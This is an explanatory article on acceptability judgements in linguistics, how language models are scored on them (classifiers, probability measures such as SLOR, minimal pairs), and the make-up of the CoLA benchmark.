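# Linguistic acceptability judgement as a test of language models, and why it was dropped from the main NLP benchmark suites

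## What is an acceptability judgement, and why do linguists rely on it?

An acceptability judgement is a speaker's decision about whether a sentence is possible in their language. English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "\*What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" Linguists mark rejected sentences with a star. Speakers need no training in grammar to make these judgements, and most could not name the rule that the second question breaks. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable.

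Such judgements are the main evidence in syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences. Since 2018 they have also been used to test language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), the source of the Betsy pair, introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications. CoLA became one of nine tasks in GLUE, a widely used suite of language-understanding tests, but GLUE's successor left it out in 2019. How much such a test can measure depends on how good the judgements are as evidence, which linguists have debated since at least the early 1960s.

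### Acceptability and its neighbours

An acceptability judgement is a speaker's report of how a sentence strikes them. Grammaticality depends on a theory, since a sentence is grammatical if the rules of a given grammar allow it. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) separate the two in *Judgment Data* because speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their heads and so cannot report on it. They can report their reaction to a sentence, much as they can report that a light is bright or that a tooth hurts. Many linguists still call these reports "grammaticality judgements", and the older literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

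Grammaticality and acceptability can differ, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped." The ordinary rules for relative clauses produce this sentence, since "the cat the dog chased" and "the mouse the cat caught" are both acceptable, yet almost everyone rejects it on first hearing. Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics in the 1950s, held that the grammar allows such sentences and that some other factor, such as a limit on memory, makes them unacceptable. Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics*, first published in 1996, warns that if theorists may blame an outside factor for any judgement that contradicts their theory, no judgement can refute it. Schütze proposes studying those factors directly, until linguists can show on independent grounds when one of them is affecting a judgement.

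Acceptability is also distinct from truth ("Paris is the capital of Spain" is false but perfectly good English) and even from making sense. Chomsky's best-known example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is nonsense, but a speaker will read it aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, and will read the same words in reverse order as a list. Acceptability is harder to separate from plausibility. Linguists mark "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour" as unacceptable, though the problem is how long falls take, and Warstadt and colleagues left sentences of this sort out of their corpus. They also left out sentences that only break school rules, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with". Children learn such rules from teachers and do not pick them up for themselves, so in linguistic theory the rules do not count as part of a native speaker's knowledge of grammar.

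Frequency is also a poor guide to acceptability. Schütze and Sprouse warn that a sentence's absence from even a web-sized corpus is no evidence that it is unacceptable. Finding the sentence there is not evidence that it is acceptable either, because people make slips that they would reject a moment later.

### Why judgements became the main evidence

Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) set linguists an aim that is hard to pursue without acceptability judgements. As Warstadt and colleagues summarise it, an adequate grammar generates all and only the strings of words that native speakers judge acceptable. The grammar is a finite set of rules, and it generates a string if applying some sequence of those rules yields that string.

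To test whether a grammar yields all the sentences of a language, a linguist can collect sentences that people say and see whether the rules yield them. Testing whether it yields only those sentences requires finding strings that the rules yield and speakers reject. Suppose a grammar of English forms questions by replacing any noun phrase with "what" and moving it to the front, with the usual adjustments to the verb. From "Betsy painted a picture of a horse" it yields the acceptable question "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" From "A picture of a horse was painted by Betsy" it yields the unacceptable "*What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" A linguist could not discover this error just by listening to people speak, because most acceptable sentences would be as absent from the sample as the second question.

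Schütze lists this negative information among four reasons for using judgements. Judgements also let linguists study constructions too rare in speech to collect, and separate what a speaker regards as a sentence from the slips and unfinished utterances common in recordings. The remaining reason is that judging reveals the structure of language by setting aside its communicative uses. Schütze calls this reason more controversial, since it presupposes that knowledge of grammar is separate from the rest of language use.

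Chomsky proposed building the grammar on clear cases, which speakers' judgements could settle, and using the simplest grammar that handled those correctly to decide the doubtful ones. Schütze objects that nobody had defined what makes a case clear, so investigators could choose the cases that suited their theory.

Linguists have continued to rely on judgements. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, estimated that *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of generative syntax, published about 3,600 distinct English data points between 2001 and 2010. Nearly half were judgements of whether a sentence is acceptable, and most of the others were judgements of what a sentence can mean. Only three syntax articles in that decade reported a formal experiment.

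### Can a few linguists' judgements be trusted?

In the usual informal practice, linguists judge the examples in their own papers and perhaps ask some colleagues. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, criticised this for two reasons. A single example may sound bad because of its particular words, whatever its structure. Linguists who know the hypothesis may also be biased towards judgements that support it, and the colleagues they ask may know it too or want to please them. Their example was a claim, used by several theories, that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?" Experiments with people who did not know the theories did not support this claim.

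Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff replied in the same journal. They agreed that theorists' judgements are open to bias, but thought that requiring an experiment for every judgement would cripple the field, especially for languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They also disputed the example, because the experiment had no control in which an ordinary phrase replaced the third question word. In their own judgement, "what who carried last week" is worse than both "what who carried" and "what who carried when". If they are right, some bad questions with two question words really are worse than their counterparts with three.

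A few hand-picked examples cannot show how common bad judgements are. Sprouse and Almeida's (2012) *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax* therefore tested all 469 US English data points in David Adger's popular textbook *Core Syntax*, which also supplied sentences to CoLA. The 440 linguistically naive participants either answered yes or no or rated each sentence numerically against a reference sentence. At least 98% of the textbook's judgements replicated. Such a high rate is not very surprising, because a textbook author has every reason to choose examples that nobody disputes.

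Research articles are a harder case. Sprouse and colleagues randomly sampled starred or queried examples from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry* and matched each with an acceptable control. This gave 150 pairs, 148 of which remain in the published analysis. To meet the objection about particular words, they wrote eight versions of every pair. They recruited 936 people online and assigned 312 to each of three tasks. One group gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence set at 100, another rated sentences from 1 to 7, and the third chose the better sentence in each pair. Depending on the task and the statistical test, between 85% and 99% of the pairs matched the published judgements. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the 95% figure, with a margin of error of a little over five points, from the forced-choice task, which is the most sensitive to small differences. They add that the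 comparison cannot show who is right where the two methods disagree. Naive participants may be reacting to a rare word or an odd scenario that a linguist would know to discount.

Sprouse and colleagues suggested that 95% might be good enough for informal judgements, because experimental psychologists accept a 5% risk of a false positive when they test for an effect. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016) reject this comparison in *SNAP judgments*, because the psychologist's threshold applies to a test that somebody has run, with data on the size of that particular effect. Informal judgements come with no such data, so readers cannot tell which 5% to doubt. With 33 English examples in the average article, that is an average of more than one doubtful judgement per article.

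Their own replication, on 100 new pairs from the same volumes, gave similar results. The rating task and the forced choice each confirmed 92 pairs, 89 pairs passed both, and 95 passed at least one. So the two teams agree fairly closely on the facts but differ over how much error a field should tolerate when checking is easy.

Mahowald and colleagues show how few judgements are needed to check a contrast. If five people each judge a different pair of sentences illustrating the same contrast, and all five pick the predicted sentence, then about 91% of answers in a large experiment should favour it, and with 95% confidence at least 75% will. Five people are enough because the calculation also uses results from 100 pairs already tested. Those results suggest treating a contrast that a linguist finds clear as if it already had about 5.9 votes for the predicted sentence and 1.1 against. Five more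 votes in favour make 10.9 out of 12, or 91%. Without the starting votes, the same assurance would take twelve unanimous people. The method therefore works only for contrasts about which the linguist is already confident, and a split vote means that a proper experiment is needed.

All of this concerns English. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, tested published Hebrew contrasts on 76 volunteers and Japanese contrasts on 98, and about half of the contrasts did not replicate. They had chosen contrasts they already found questionable, so the result does not estimate the error rate in either language. It does suggest that weak judgements get published and that a linguist who speaks the language can often spot them.

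The evidence is generally reassuring for a test made of English examples, about half of them from textbooks. But the replications on journal examples compared paired sentences, while CoLA labels each sentence by itself. The comparisons don't fully support CoLA's labels, because a sentence can be clearly worse than its partner without being clearly bad.

### Do judgements come in degrees?

Speakers' reactions to sentences come in degrees. Mahowald and colleagues found that the differences within their sentence pairs ranged from nothing to very large, with no sudden jump. In about half of the pairs, participants chose the predicted sentence more than 90% of the time, and in the rest the preference was weaker or, in a few cases, went the other way. Linguists have long had marks for intermediate cases, such as "?" and "??", though they use them loosely. Fred Householder, who claimed both the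 credit and the blame for introducing the star around 1958, complained by 1973 that it might mean "I would never say this" or merely "people say this, but not where I come from". Schütze describes an unusually careful study of Icelandic in which Andrews used six grades, from a tick to a double star, which meant "horrible". Of 20 sentences that Andrews put to between 12 and 17 speakers, only three got a tick from everybody.

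Linguists have also disagreed about whether the grammar itself is a matter of degree. In the early 1970s Haj Ross and George Lakoff argued that it is, and that rules of grammar apply more or less strongly. Thomas Bever answered that a grammar sorts sentences into two classes and that the differences of degree come from how people process the sentences. Ratings alone cannot settle the disagreement, because people can give graded ratings even for a category with sharp boundaries. In an experiment that Schütze recounts, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people how good an example of an even number various numbers were. People gave graded answers and agreed with one another about the grades, though they all knew that a number is either even or not.

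Published examples are still mostly marked as simply acceptable or unacceptable. Linguists construct them to be clear, and the dominant theories predict only whether a sentence belongs to the language. Warstadt and colleagues found intermediate marks on fewer than 3% of examples in the publications behind CoLA, and they settled on two labels. Jey Han Lau and colleagues had argued that acceptability is inherently graded and had modelled it that way. Warstadt and colleagues did not settle whether acceptability is graded in general, but replied that two labels are enough for sentences designed to be clearly acceptable or unacceptable. With only two labels, a sentence that many speakers would hesitate over gets the same label as a jumble of words.

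### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. For example, it should give "cup" a high probability and "of" a very low one after "She poured the tea into a". Current models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a computer feeds it examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

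Pretraining trains the network on very large amounts of ordinary text. The training program hides a word, either the next one or one in the middle of a passage, and the network has to predict it. The hidden word is the right answer, so nobody needs to label the text. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting weights further on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task. For acceptability, each example is a sentence labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and a small extra layer turns the network's internal representation of the sentence into a yes or a no.

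Warstadt and colleagues thought CoLA's roughly ten thousand labelled sentences were probably too few to train a network from scratch, so in 2018 they pretrained one to tell real sentences from fake ones, which required no labels from linguists. They then trained a small classifier on CoLA that used what the network had learned.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a rule for scoring answers, so that researchers can compare models. Its organisers usually publish labelled training examples, keep the test labels private and rank submissions on a public leaderboard. GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) each combine several such tasks and average the scores. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score that people get on the same labels. CoLA's labels are, wherever possible, the judgements that linguists published with their own examples, so its human baseline measures how often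 other people agree with those linguists.

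## How can a language model be made to give an acceptability judgement?

A language model assigns probabilities to words, so researchers need a further step to get an acceptability judgement from it. They use four methods. They train a classifier on labelled sentences, convert the model's probability for a sentence into a score and set a threshold, compare its probabilities for the two sentences of a minimal pair, or ask it directly whether a sentence is acceptable. The same model can do well by one method and badly by another, so a claim that a model knows grammar depends partly on the method used to test it.

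### Training a classifier

Warstadt and colleagues designed CoLA for this method. The classifier is trained on labelled sentences, then estimates the probability that each new sentence is acceptable. The output is normally yes if this probability is above one half and no otherwise.

Researchers were building such classifiers long before CoLA, and they first had to find unacceptable sentences, which native speakers rarely produce. Lawrence and colleagues took theirs from the linguistics literature in 2000, as Warstadt and colleagues later did. In *Judging Grammaticality* (2009), Wagner, Foster and van Genabith described a classifier that might help second-language learners. They made unacceptable sentences by altering acceptable ones, for example by deleting a word, inserting one or changing the form of a verb. In *Predicting Grammaticality on an Ordinal Scale* (2014), Heilman, Cahill and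 colleagues used sentences from essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. They averaged six judgements of each sentence and trained their system to predict the average, so its output was a score.

The labels teach the classifier something about acceptability, so a high score may reflect what the network learned in pretraining or what it picked up from the labelled examples. Warstadt and colleagues found that their models could learn much of what they learned from CoLA with only 300 sentences, and concluded that the models had mostly learned from the labels how to use grammatical knowledge they already had. Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, is less confident, because it is very hard to measure how much information the extra training adds.

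### Turning a probability into a score

One method needs no acceptability labels to train the model. The model takes a single sentence and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. The researcher then sets a threshold and counts every sentence above it as acceptable.

The raw probability of a sentence does not work as a measure of its acceptability, as Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) explain in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*. The probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence picked at random will be exactly that one. These chances add up to 1, so almost every sentence has a tiny probability, however good it is. One of their examples, about the firepower of Indian hunters, occurs once among the almost five million sentences of the British National Corpus. It would probably not occur at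 all in another corpus of that size, yet speakers rated its naturalness 3.69 out of 4.

Probability also depends on things that have little to do with acceptability. Each additional word multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long sentences usually have lower probabilities than short ones. Rare words also lower the probability. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is less probable because "yak" is a much rarer word. A short bad sentence made of common words can therefore be more probable than a long good one.

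Lowering the pass mark does not solve the problem. If the mark is a probability of 0.01, at most 100 sentences can reach it, because the probabilities of 101 such sentences would add up to more than 1. Any mark above zero admits only a finite number of sentences, but a language contains infinitely many.

Lau and colleagues therefore tried 13 ways of turning the probability into a score, most of which correct for length, word frequency or both. Let P(s) be the probability that the model gives sentence s, and n the number of words in it. The simplest correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the length:

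Mean LP = log P(s) / n

This is the average log probability per word. It does not keep falling as sentences get longer, so an unlimited number of sentences can pass a fixed mark. It does nothing about rare words. For those, Lau and colleagues use U(s), the unigram probability, which is the product of the words' frequencies in a large corpus and ignores their order. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein had proposed in 2012 for a different task, corrects for both length and frequency:

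SLOR = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / n

SLOR is high when the words are much more probable in this order than their frequencies alone would suggest.

An average can hide a single serious fault, so Lau and colleagues also scored words one at a time. If P(w) is the probability of word w after the words before it, and U(w) is its frequency in the corpus, then

word score = −log P(w) / log U(w)

A score of −1 means the preceding words have made w no more likely than it is in general, and a score nearer 0 means they have made it more likely. Word LP Min-1 gives the sentence the score of its lowest-scoring word, Min-2 gives it the score of the second-lowest, and so on up to Min-5.

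An invented example shows the effect of each correction. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 1 in 10 at the start of a sentence, "saw" 1 in 100 after "I", and "a" 1 in 10 after "I saw". After "I saw a", it gives "cat" 1 in 100 and "yak" 1 in a million. Without the article, it gives "cat" only 1 in 10,000 after "I saw". The corpus frequencies are 1 in 100 each for "I" and "a", 1 in 10,000 each for "saw" and "cat", and 1 in 100 million for "yak".

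In base-10 logarithms, the model's score for "I saw a cat" is −1 − 2 − 1 − 2 = −6, and its unigram score is −2 − 4 − 2 − 4 = −12. SLOR is then (−6 + 12) / 4 = 1.5. The same arithmetic for the other sentences gives:

| Sentence | log P(s) | log U(s) | Mean LP | SLOR | Worst word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −6 | −12 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| I saw a yak | −10 | −16 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
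| \*I saw cat | −7 | −10 | −2.33 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The unacceptable sentence is a thousand times as probable as the one about the yak, and it still scores higher after division by length. SLOR gives the two acceptable sentences equal scores and the unacceptable one a lower score, so a threshold of 1.25 classifies all three correctly. The word-level minimum is also lowest for the unacceptable sentence, and it occurs at "cat", where the article is missing.

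To test the measures on real sentences, Lau and colleagues needed examples with varying degrees of fault. They produced these by machine translation, which they had already used on sentences from the British National Corpus in *Measuring Gradience in Speakers' Grammaticality Judgements* (2014). In the later work they used Google Translate to translate 600 sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back into English. Online workers rated a set of 2,500 originals and back-translations for naturalness. The sentence about the hunters scored 3.69 in the original, 3.00 after translation through Spanish and 1.18 after translation through Japanese. Lau and colleagues made similar sets from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish and Russian, and also collected ratings of examples from Adger's *Core Syntax*.

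Lau and colleagues trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words each. The simplest, n-gram models, predict a word from the one, two or three words before it. The most successful on the translated sentences was a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a compressed record of all the earlier words. They compared each model's scores with people's average ratings using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. On the English Wikipedia sentences, the recurrent network's raw log probability correlated with the ratings at 0.44, SLOR at 0.57, and the best word-level measures at 0.62. A randomly chosen person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at 0.74.

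The results on the textbook examples were worse. Linguistically trained annotators removed sentences with odd meanings, leaving 133. On these, the recurrent network reached only about 0.25 with SLOR and almost 0 with Word LP Min-1. The best result, 0.51, came from using Word LP Min-1 with the simplest model, which considers only the previous word. Lau and colleagues suggest that this combination suits linguists' examples because they are short and often go wrong at a single word. Choosing the best of many combinations after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is, though they do report all of them. CoLA consists of linguists' examples too, so success on translated sentences is a poor guide to how well these scores will work on it.

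Turning a score into a judgement also requires a pass mark, which has to be set using labelled sentences. Warstadt and colleagues found the best mark for Word LP Min-1 on 90% of CoLA's test sentences, applied it to the remaining 10%, and repeated this to cover the whole set. The resulting judgements scored about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a well-chosen mark cannot separate grammar from meaning. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not distinguish the two, but point out that people's judgements mix them too.

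### Comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair

If the two sentences in a pair have nearly the same words and length, the effects of word choice and length on their probabilities largely cancel out. The model is correct if it gives the higher probability to the sentence that speakers accept. For example, it should give "Maryann should leave" a higher probability than "\*Maryann should leaving". This method requires no probability cutoff and no further training.

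The method cannot show whether a sentence is acceptable in itself, and neither can the paired replications of linguists' judgements. This is partly why Warstadt and colleagues chose single sentences for CoLA. Guessing also gets half the pairs right, and the cancelling is often incomplete because many pairs differ by a word. Vázquez Martínez scored 2,365 pairs with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Choosing the sentence with the higher raw log probability was correct for 67% of pairs, and choosing by SLOR was correct for 75%.

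### Asking the model in words

Current chatbots can answer a question such as "Is this sentence grammatical in English?" with a yes or no, or with a rating. Linguists ask speakers similar questions, and the method works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

To answer correctly, a model must know the grammar and also connect the question with that knowledge. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. On this view, asking underestimates what models know, and probabilities are better evidence. Leivada, Günther and Dentella had already objected in 2024 that testing people and models by different standards overestimates the models. Both points have some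 force, because probabilities are better evidence of what a model has learned about sentences, while answers in words are better evidence of whether it can report a judgement as a person does.

### Can probability stand in for a judgement?

Beyond scoring models, Lau and colleagues wanted to show that people's knowledge of grammar could be probabilistic, with no sharp line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

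Lau and colleagues began by showing that individual speakers make graded judgements. An average can look graded even if every speaker answers only yes or no, so they looked at individual ratings on a sliding scale. The experiments with even numbers suggest that people may also use the middle of a scale just because it is there. The researchers therefore had people use the same slider to rate numbers from odd to even and drawings of bodies from thin to fat. People rarely chose the middle for numbers but often did for bodies, and the ratings of sentences looked much more like those of bodies.

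Lau and colleagues accept that a two-class grammar is still possible if the gradations come from processing, as Bever held. But they argue that nobody has worked out such a combined theory in enough detail to predict ratings across a wide range of sentences. Their language models do predict them, if imperfectly, and so have support that the rival theory lacks. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016), a comment on an early round of the dispute, says the correlations give the graded view some support, since that view predicts them, but are not conclusive. It adds that their modest size does not refute the view either, because the models were simple.

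Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, object that a correlation with graded ratings can test only theories that predict graded acceptability. Most syntacticians attribute the gradations to mental processes other than grammar and design experiments to cancel them out. Sprouse and colleagues also doubt that errors made by Google Translate include the contrasts on which theories of syntax depend. Lau and colleagues, by contrast, consider linguists' examples too short and simple to represent the language that speakers learn from.

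Sprouse and colleagues tested two of the models, a trigram model and a recurrent network, on three sets of linguists' material. They used SLOR throughout, to avoid picking whichever measure did best. The first set came from the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample that Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida had tested in 2013, and the second came from Adger's textbook. The third was all 120 orders of the words in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". These have identical unigram probabilities, so any difference in SLOR comes from word order. Participants compared the orders two at a time, and Sprouse and colleagues ranked them with the Elo system used for chess players. Three orders ranked above Chomsky's original, including "Green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

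| Measure | Journal examples | Textbook examples | "Colorless" orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings explained by SLOR | 13–15% | 27–31% | 10–20% |
| The same, with SLOR cut into two classes | 14–18% | 26–29% | not tested |
| Variation explained by linguists' own labels | 61% | 75% | not tested |
| Contrasts where SLOR favours the wrong sentence | 23–24% | 12–15% | 12–35% |

For the second row, Sprouse and colleagues gave each model the dividing line that suited it best, but the linguists' labels still explained far more of the variation. This comparison favours the labels because they come from human judgements, so the third row shows how well one set of human judgements predicts another. Sprouse and colleagues concede that this is a bit circular for the journal examples, and that nobody has a single explicit grammar that yields all those labels. They therefore treat 61% as an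 upper limit on what such a grammar could do.

The last row is more damaging to the models, which on almost a quarter of the journal contrasts gave the higher score to the sentence that speakers had rated worse. Their errors included cases of agreement, ellipsis and links between distant words. The comparison with the theory is unequal, because Sprouse and colleagues kept only contrasts that their participants had confirmed, so a theory based on the published judgements could not fail. The models' errors still count against them. The choice of model also mattered, as the trigram model was wrong in 35% of comparisons on the "colorless" orders and the recurrent network in 12%.

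Chomsky argued that a theory based on the probability of word strings would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reverse as equally unlikely. Sprouse and colleagues note that a trigram model makes the reversed version about 38 times less probable, which weakens the example as evidence. They conclude that the models of Lau and colleagues gain some ability to explain gradations in acceptability but lose many of the contrasts that syntacticians care about. They leave open whether better networks could recover these contrasts without in effect reproducing existing theories of syntax.

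The dispute is about human grammar, and a probability score can be a useful test of a model whichever side is right. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), which restates the work of Lau and colleagues for newer models, still leaves open whether grammaticality has degrees. But the 2018 scores were an inadequate substitute for individual judgements, because they reversed so many contrasts that speakers agree on.

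### How context changes judgements

The experiments so far showed people sentences on their own, but speakers usually meet them in a text or conversation. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) measured how context affects ratings. The researchers translated 50 sentences from English Wikipedia into four other languages and back, which gave 250 sentences including the originals. One group of people rated each sentence alone on a four-point scale. A second group first read the three sentences that came before it in the article, and a third first read three sentences from an unrelated article. Both of these groups had to identify the topic of the passage, which made it likely that they had read it.

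Context pulled the ratings towards the middle. With the real preceding sentences, bad sentences gained 0.45 points on average and good ones lost 0.08. Lau and colleagues think that reading the passage takes up attention, so people make more mistakes in rating the sentence, and mistakes at either end of a scale can only move the average inwards. If readers were simply more forgiving when they could see what a sentence was meant to contribute, that would not explain why good sentences lost points or why unrelated passages had a similar effect. Relevance also had an effect, as sentences got consistently higher ratings after their real context than after an unrelated one.

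These shifts hardly changed how the sentences ranked. Average ratings with and without real context correlated at 0.94. Judging sentences in isolation therefore has little effect on how they compare, but it could change the judgement of a borderline sentence when the only choices are yes and no.

The same work tested newer models, including BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Multiplying its predictions for each word of a sentence does not give a true probability, because the totals for all sentences do not add up to 1, but the result can still serve as a score. The best correction for BERT was PenLP, which adjusts for length less strongly than plain division does:

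PenLP = log P(s) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8

With this score, the better of two versions of BERT correlated with people's ratings at 0.70, close to the 0.75 correlation between one person's ratings and those of the rest. Adding the real context raised BERT's correlation to 0.72. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts each word only from those before it, context raised SLOR's correlation from 0.38 to 0.60. These gains appeared even when the human ratings came from people who had seen no context. Ratings from two halves of the group of raters correlated at 0.92, so the models were still well short of a group's average.

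### Matching the size of a contrast

A comparison of two sentences ignores how far apart they are. Vázquez Martínez's Acceptability Delta Criterion requires a model to match both the direction and the size of the difference that people perceive. It first puts the human ratings and the model's scores on a common scale, on which 0 is the average sentence and 1 is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. For each pair, Δh is the human rating of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one, and Δm is the same difference in the model's scores. The model passes if

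sign(Δh) = sign(Δm) and |Δh − Δm| < δ

where δ is the largest gap allowed between the two differences. Vázquez Martínez recommends 0.5.

People rated "John tried to win" at 1.45 and "John tried himself to win" at −0.87, a difference of 2.32. A trigram model also scored the first sentence higher, but by only 0.63. It passes an ordinary comparison but fails the criterion even with δ set at 1, because the two differences are 1.69 apart. People rated "Sarah counted the change accurately" only 0.02 higher than "Sarah accurately counted the change", though the source marks the second as unacceptable. The trigram model's difference was close in size, at −0.16, but the model failed because it scored the second sentence higher.

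Vázquez Martínez applied the criterion to the 2,365 pairs mentioned earlier, which come from the same journal and textbook collections that Sprouse and colleagues used. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model passed. The BERT figures are for the largest of the three versions that distinguishes capital letters.

| Model | Ordinary comparison | δ = 1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT after pretraining only | 87% | 66% | 38% |
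| BERT fine-tuned on CoLA | 94% | 56% | 31% |
| Trigram model with SLOR | 75% | 52% | 30% |

Fine-tuning on CoLA made BERT better at choosing the right sentence and worse at matching the size of the contrast. On the size of the contrast, BERT did hardly better than a trigram model, which looks back only two words, despite having hundreds of millions of weights. The fine-tuned versions were almost always more than 90% confident in one label or the other, which left little room for intermediate scores. Vázquez Martínez blames CoLA's yes-or-no labels.

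That near-tie probably reflects the criterion as much as it reflects BERT. Vázquez Martínez describes the choice of 0.5 as a first approximation, and the ranking of the two BERT models depends on whether the size of a contrast counts. Raw scores also vary with length and word frequency, which stretches the scale and makes a model's contrasts look small. The trigram model passed on only 17% of pairs with raw log probability, against 30% with SLOR, and the scores for BERT without fine-tuning had no such correction. The paper also doesn't report how often one person's ratings would pass against the group's average, so the 38% figure cannot show how far BERT was from an ordinary speaker.

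## What is in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, and how is it scored?

CoLA contains 10,657 sentences from 23 publications, and 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues used linguists' examples because linguists write them to isolate one construction, so an unacceptable example usually has a single fault that a reader can identify. A faulty sentence from a learner or a machine translation program may have several.

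### Where the sentences come from

The 23 publications cover many topics at several levels of difficulty. The oldest is John Robert Ross's 1967 dissertation on the limits to moving phrases out of their usual position, and the newest are two textbooks from 2013. Three sources supply more than two fifths of the corpus: Kim and Sells's undergraduate textbook (1,965 sentences), Beth Levin's reference work on English verbs (1,459) and Ross's dissertation (1,029). The smallest source, a 2005 article by Chris Collins on the passive, supplies 66.

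This choice of sources affects what the test measures. Levin's book lists thousands of verbs with the sentence patterns each one allows, so a model needs to know a lot about individual verbs. Mistakes in the form of a word, such as a plural verb after a singular subject, are much rarer, at about 6% of the examples by Warstadt and colleagues' estimate. The share of acceptable sentences also varies by source, from 57% in an article on relative clauses to 85% in Jim Miller's textbook. That share reflects how many unacceptable examples each author chose to print, not how often speakers produce them.

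Warstadt and colleagues kept the acceptable examples but excluded four kinds of unacceptable ones. The first two were the implausible sentences and the breaches of school rules described earlier. The third was sentences that are unacceptable only under a particular meaning. Linguists star "He loves John" to show that it cannot mean that John loves himself, but the sentence is acceptable if "he" is someone else. A classifier receives only the words, so there is no simple way to tell it which meaning to consider. The fourth was sentences with invented words, such as "\*This train is arrivable", because many models of the time had a fixed vocabulary and could not process words outside it.

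The remaining bad sentences have three kinds of fault. Some have a word in the wrong form, like "\*Maryann should leaving". Others have an impossible structure, like "\*What did Bill buy potatoes and?" The rest combine words whose meanings do not fit, like "\*Kim persuaded it to rain", since "persuade" needs somebody to be persuaded.

Of the few examples with intermediate marks, the corpus builders dropped those marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "?\*" as unacceptable. The most doubtful sentences are therefore missing from CoLA, which probably makes the test a little easier.

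The compilers also edited some examples by hand. Linguists often save space by printing two examples as one, as in "Betsy gave/\*donated Andy a book", which the compilers split into two sentences with different labels. To avoid rare words, they allowed only the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, so "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily". The subject of the new verb is still the thing acted on. They also completed some fragments, turning "\*The Bill's book" into "\*The Bill's book has a red cover". Edited sentences kept their original labels, although the linguists had not judged the new wording.

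### Some of the sentences

Some items are easy for any English speaker to judge, and others depend on fine distinctions. The sentences below come from samples that Warstadt and colleagues published and from *cola / test.csv*, a partial copy of the corpus that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

| Sentence | Label | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Terry is happy. | unacceptable | Two people need a plural verb |
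| The jeweller inscribed the ring with the name. | acceptable | The object of "inscribe" can be the thing written on |
| The jeweller scribbled the contract with his name. | unacceptable | The object of "scribble" cannot |
| Any owl hunts mice. | acceptable | "Any" can introduce a general claim about owls |
| Usually, any lion is majestic. | unacceptable | "Any" does not combine with "usually" in such a claim |
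| I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl. | acceptable | Speakers can name a topic and then use a pronoun for it |

The last sentence would look like a mistake in an essay, but it is normal in conversation, and CoLA's labels follow what speakers accept.

A few labels are wrong because of copying errors. A sample of 100 consecutive training sentences on Hugging Face includes "He attributed to a short circuit the fire which." and "is taller than that man.", which are clearly parts of longer sentences but are both labelled "acceptable". The sample comes from a single stretch of the corpus, so it can't give an error rate for the whole. Errors of this kind in the test data would lower the score of a model that judged the sentences correctly.

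### Training sentences and test sentences

CoLA has two test sets. Neither contains training sentences, because a model may remember the labels of sentences it was trained on. The in-domain test sentences come from the same publications as the training sentences, and the out-of-domain ones come from other publications.

| Part of the corpus | Publications | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
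| In-domain | 17 | 8,551 | 527 | 530 |
| Out-of-domain | 6 | none | 516 | 533 |

Researchers use the development sentences to compare versions of a model and decide when to stop training, and the test sentences only for the final score. The two domains help them detect two kinds of failure: memorising particular sentences, and learning the habits and favourite topics of particular authors. The out-of-domain publications are a general textbook and five works on narrower subjects, such as sluicing, the construction in "Somebody called, but I don't know who".

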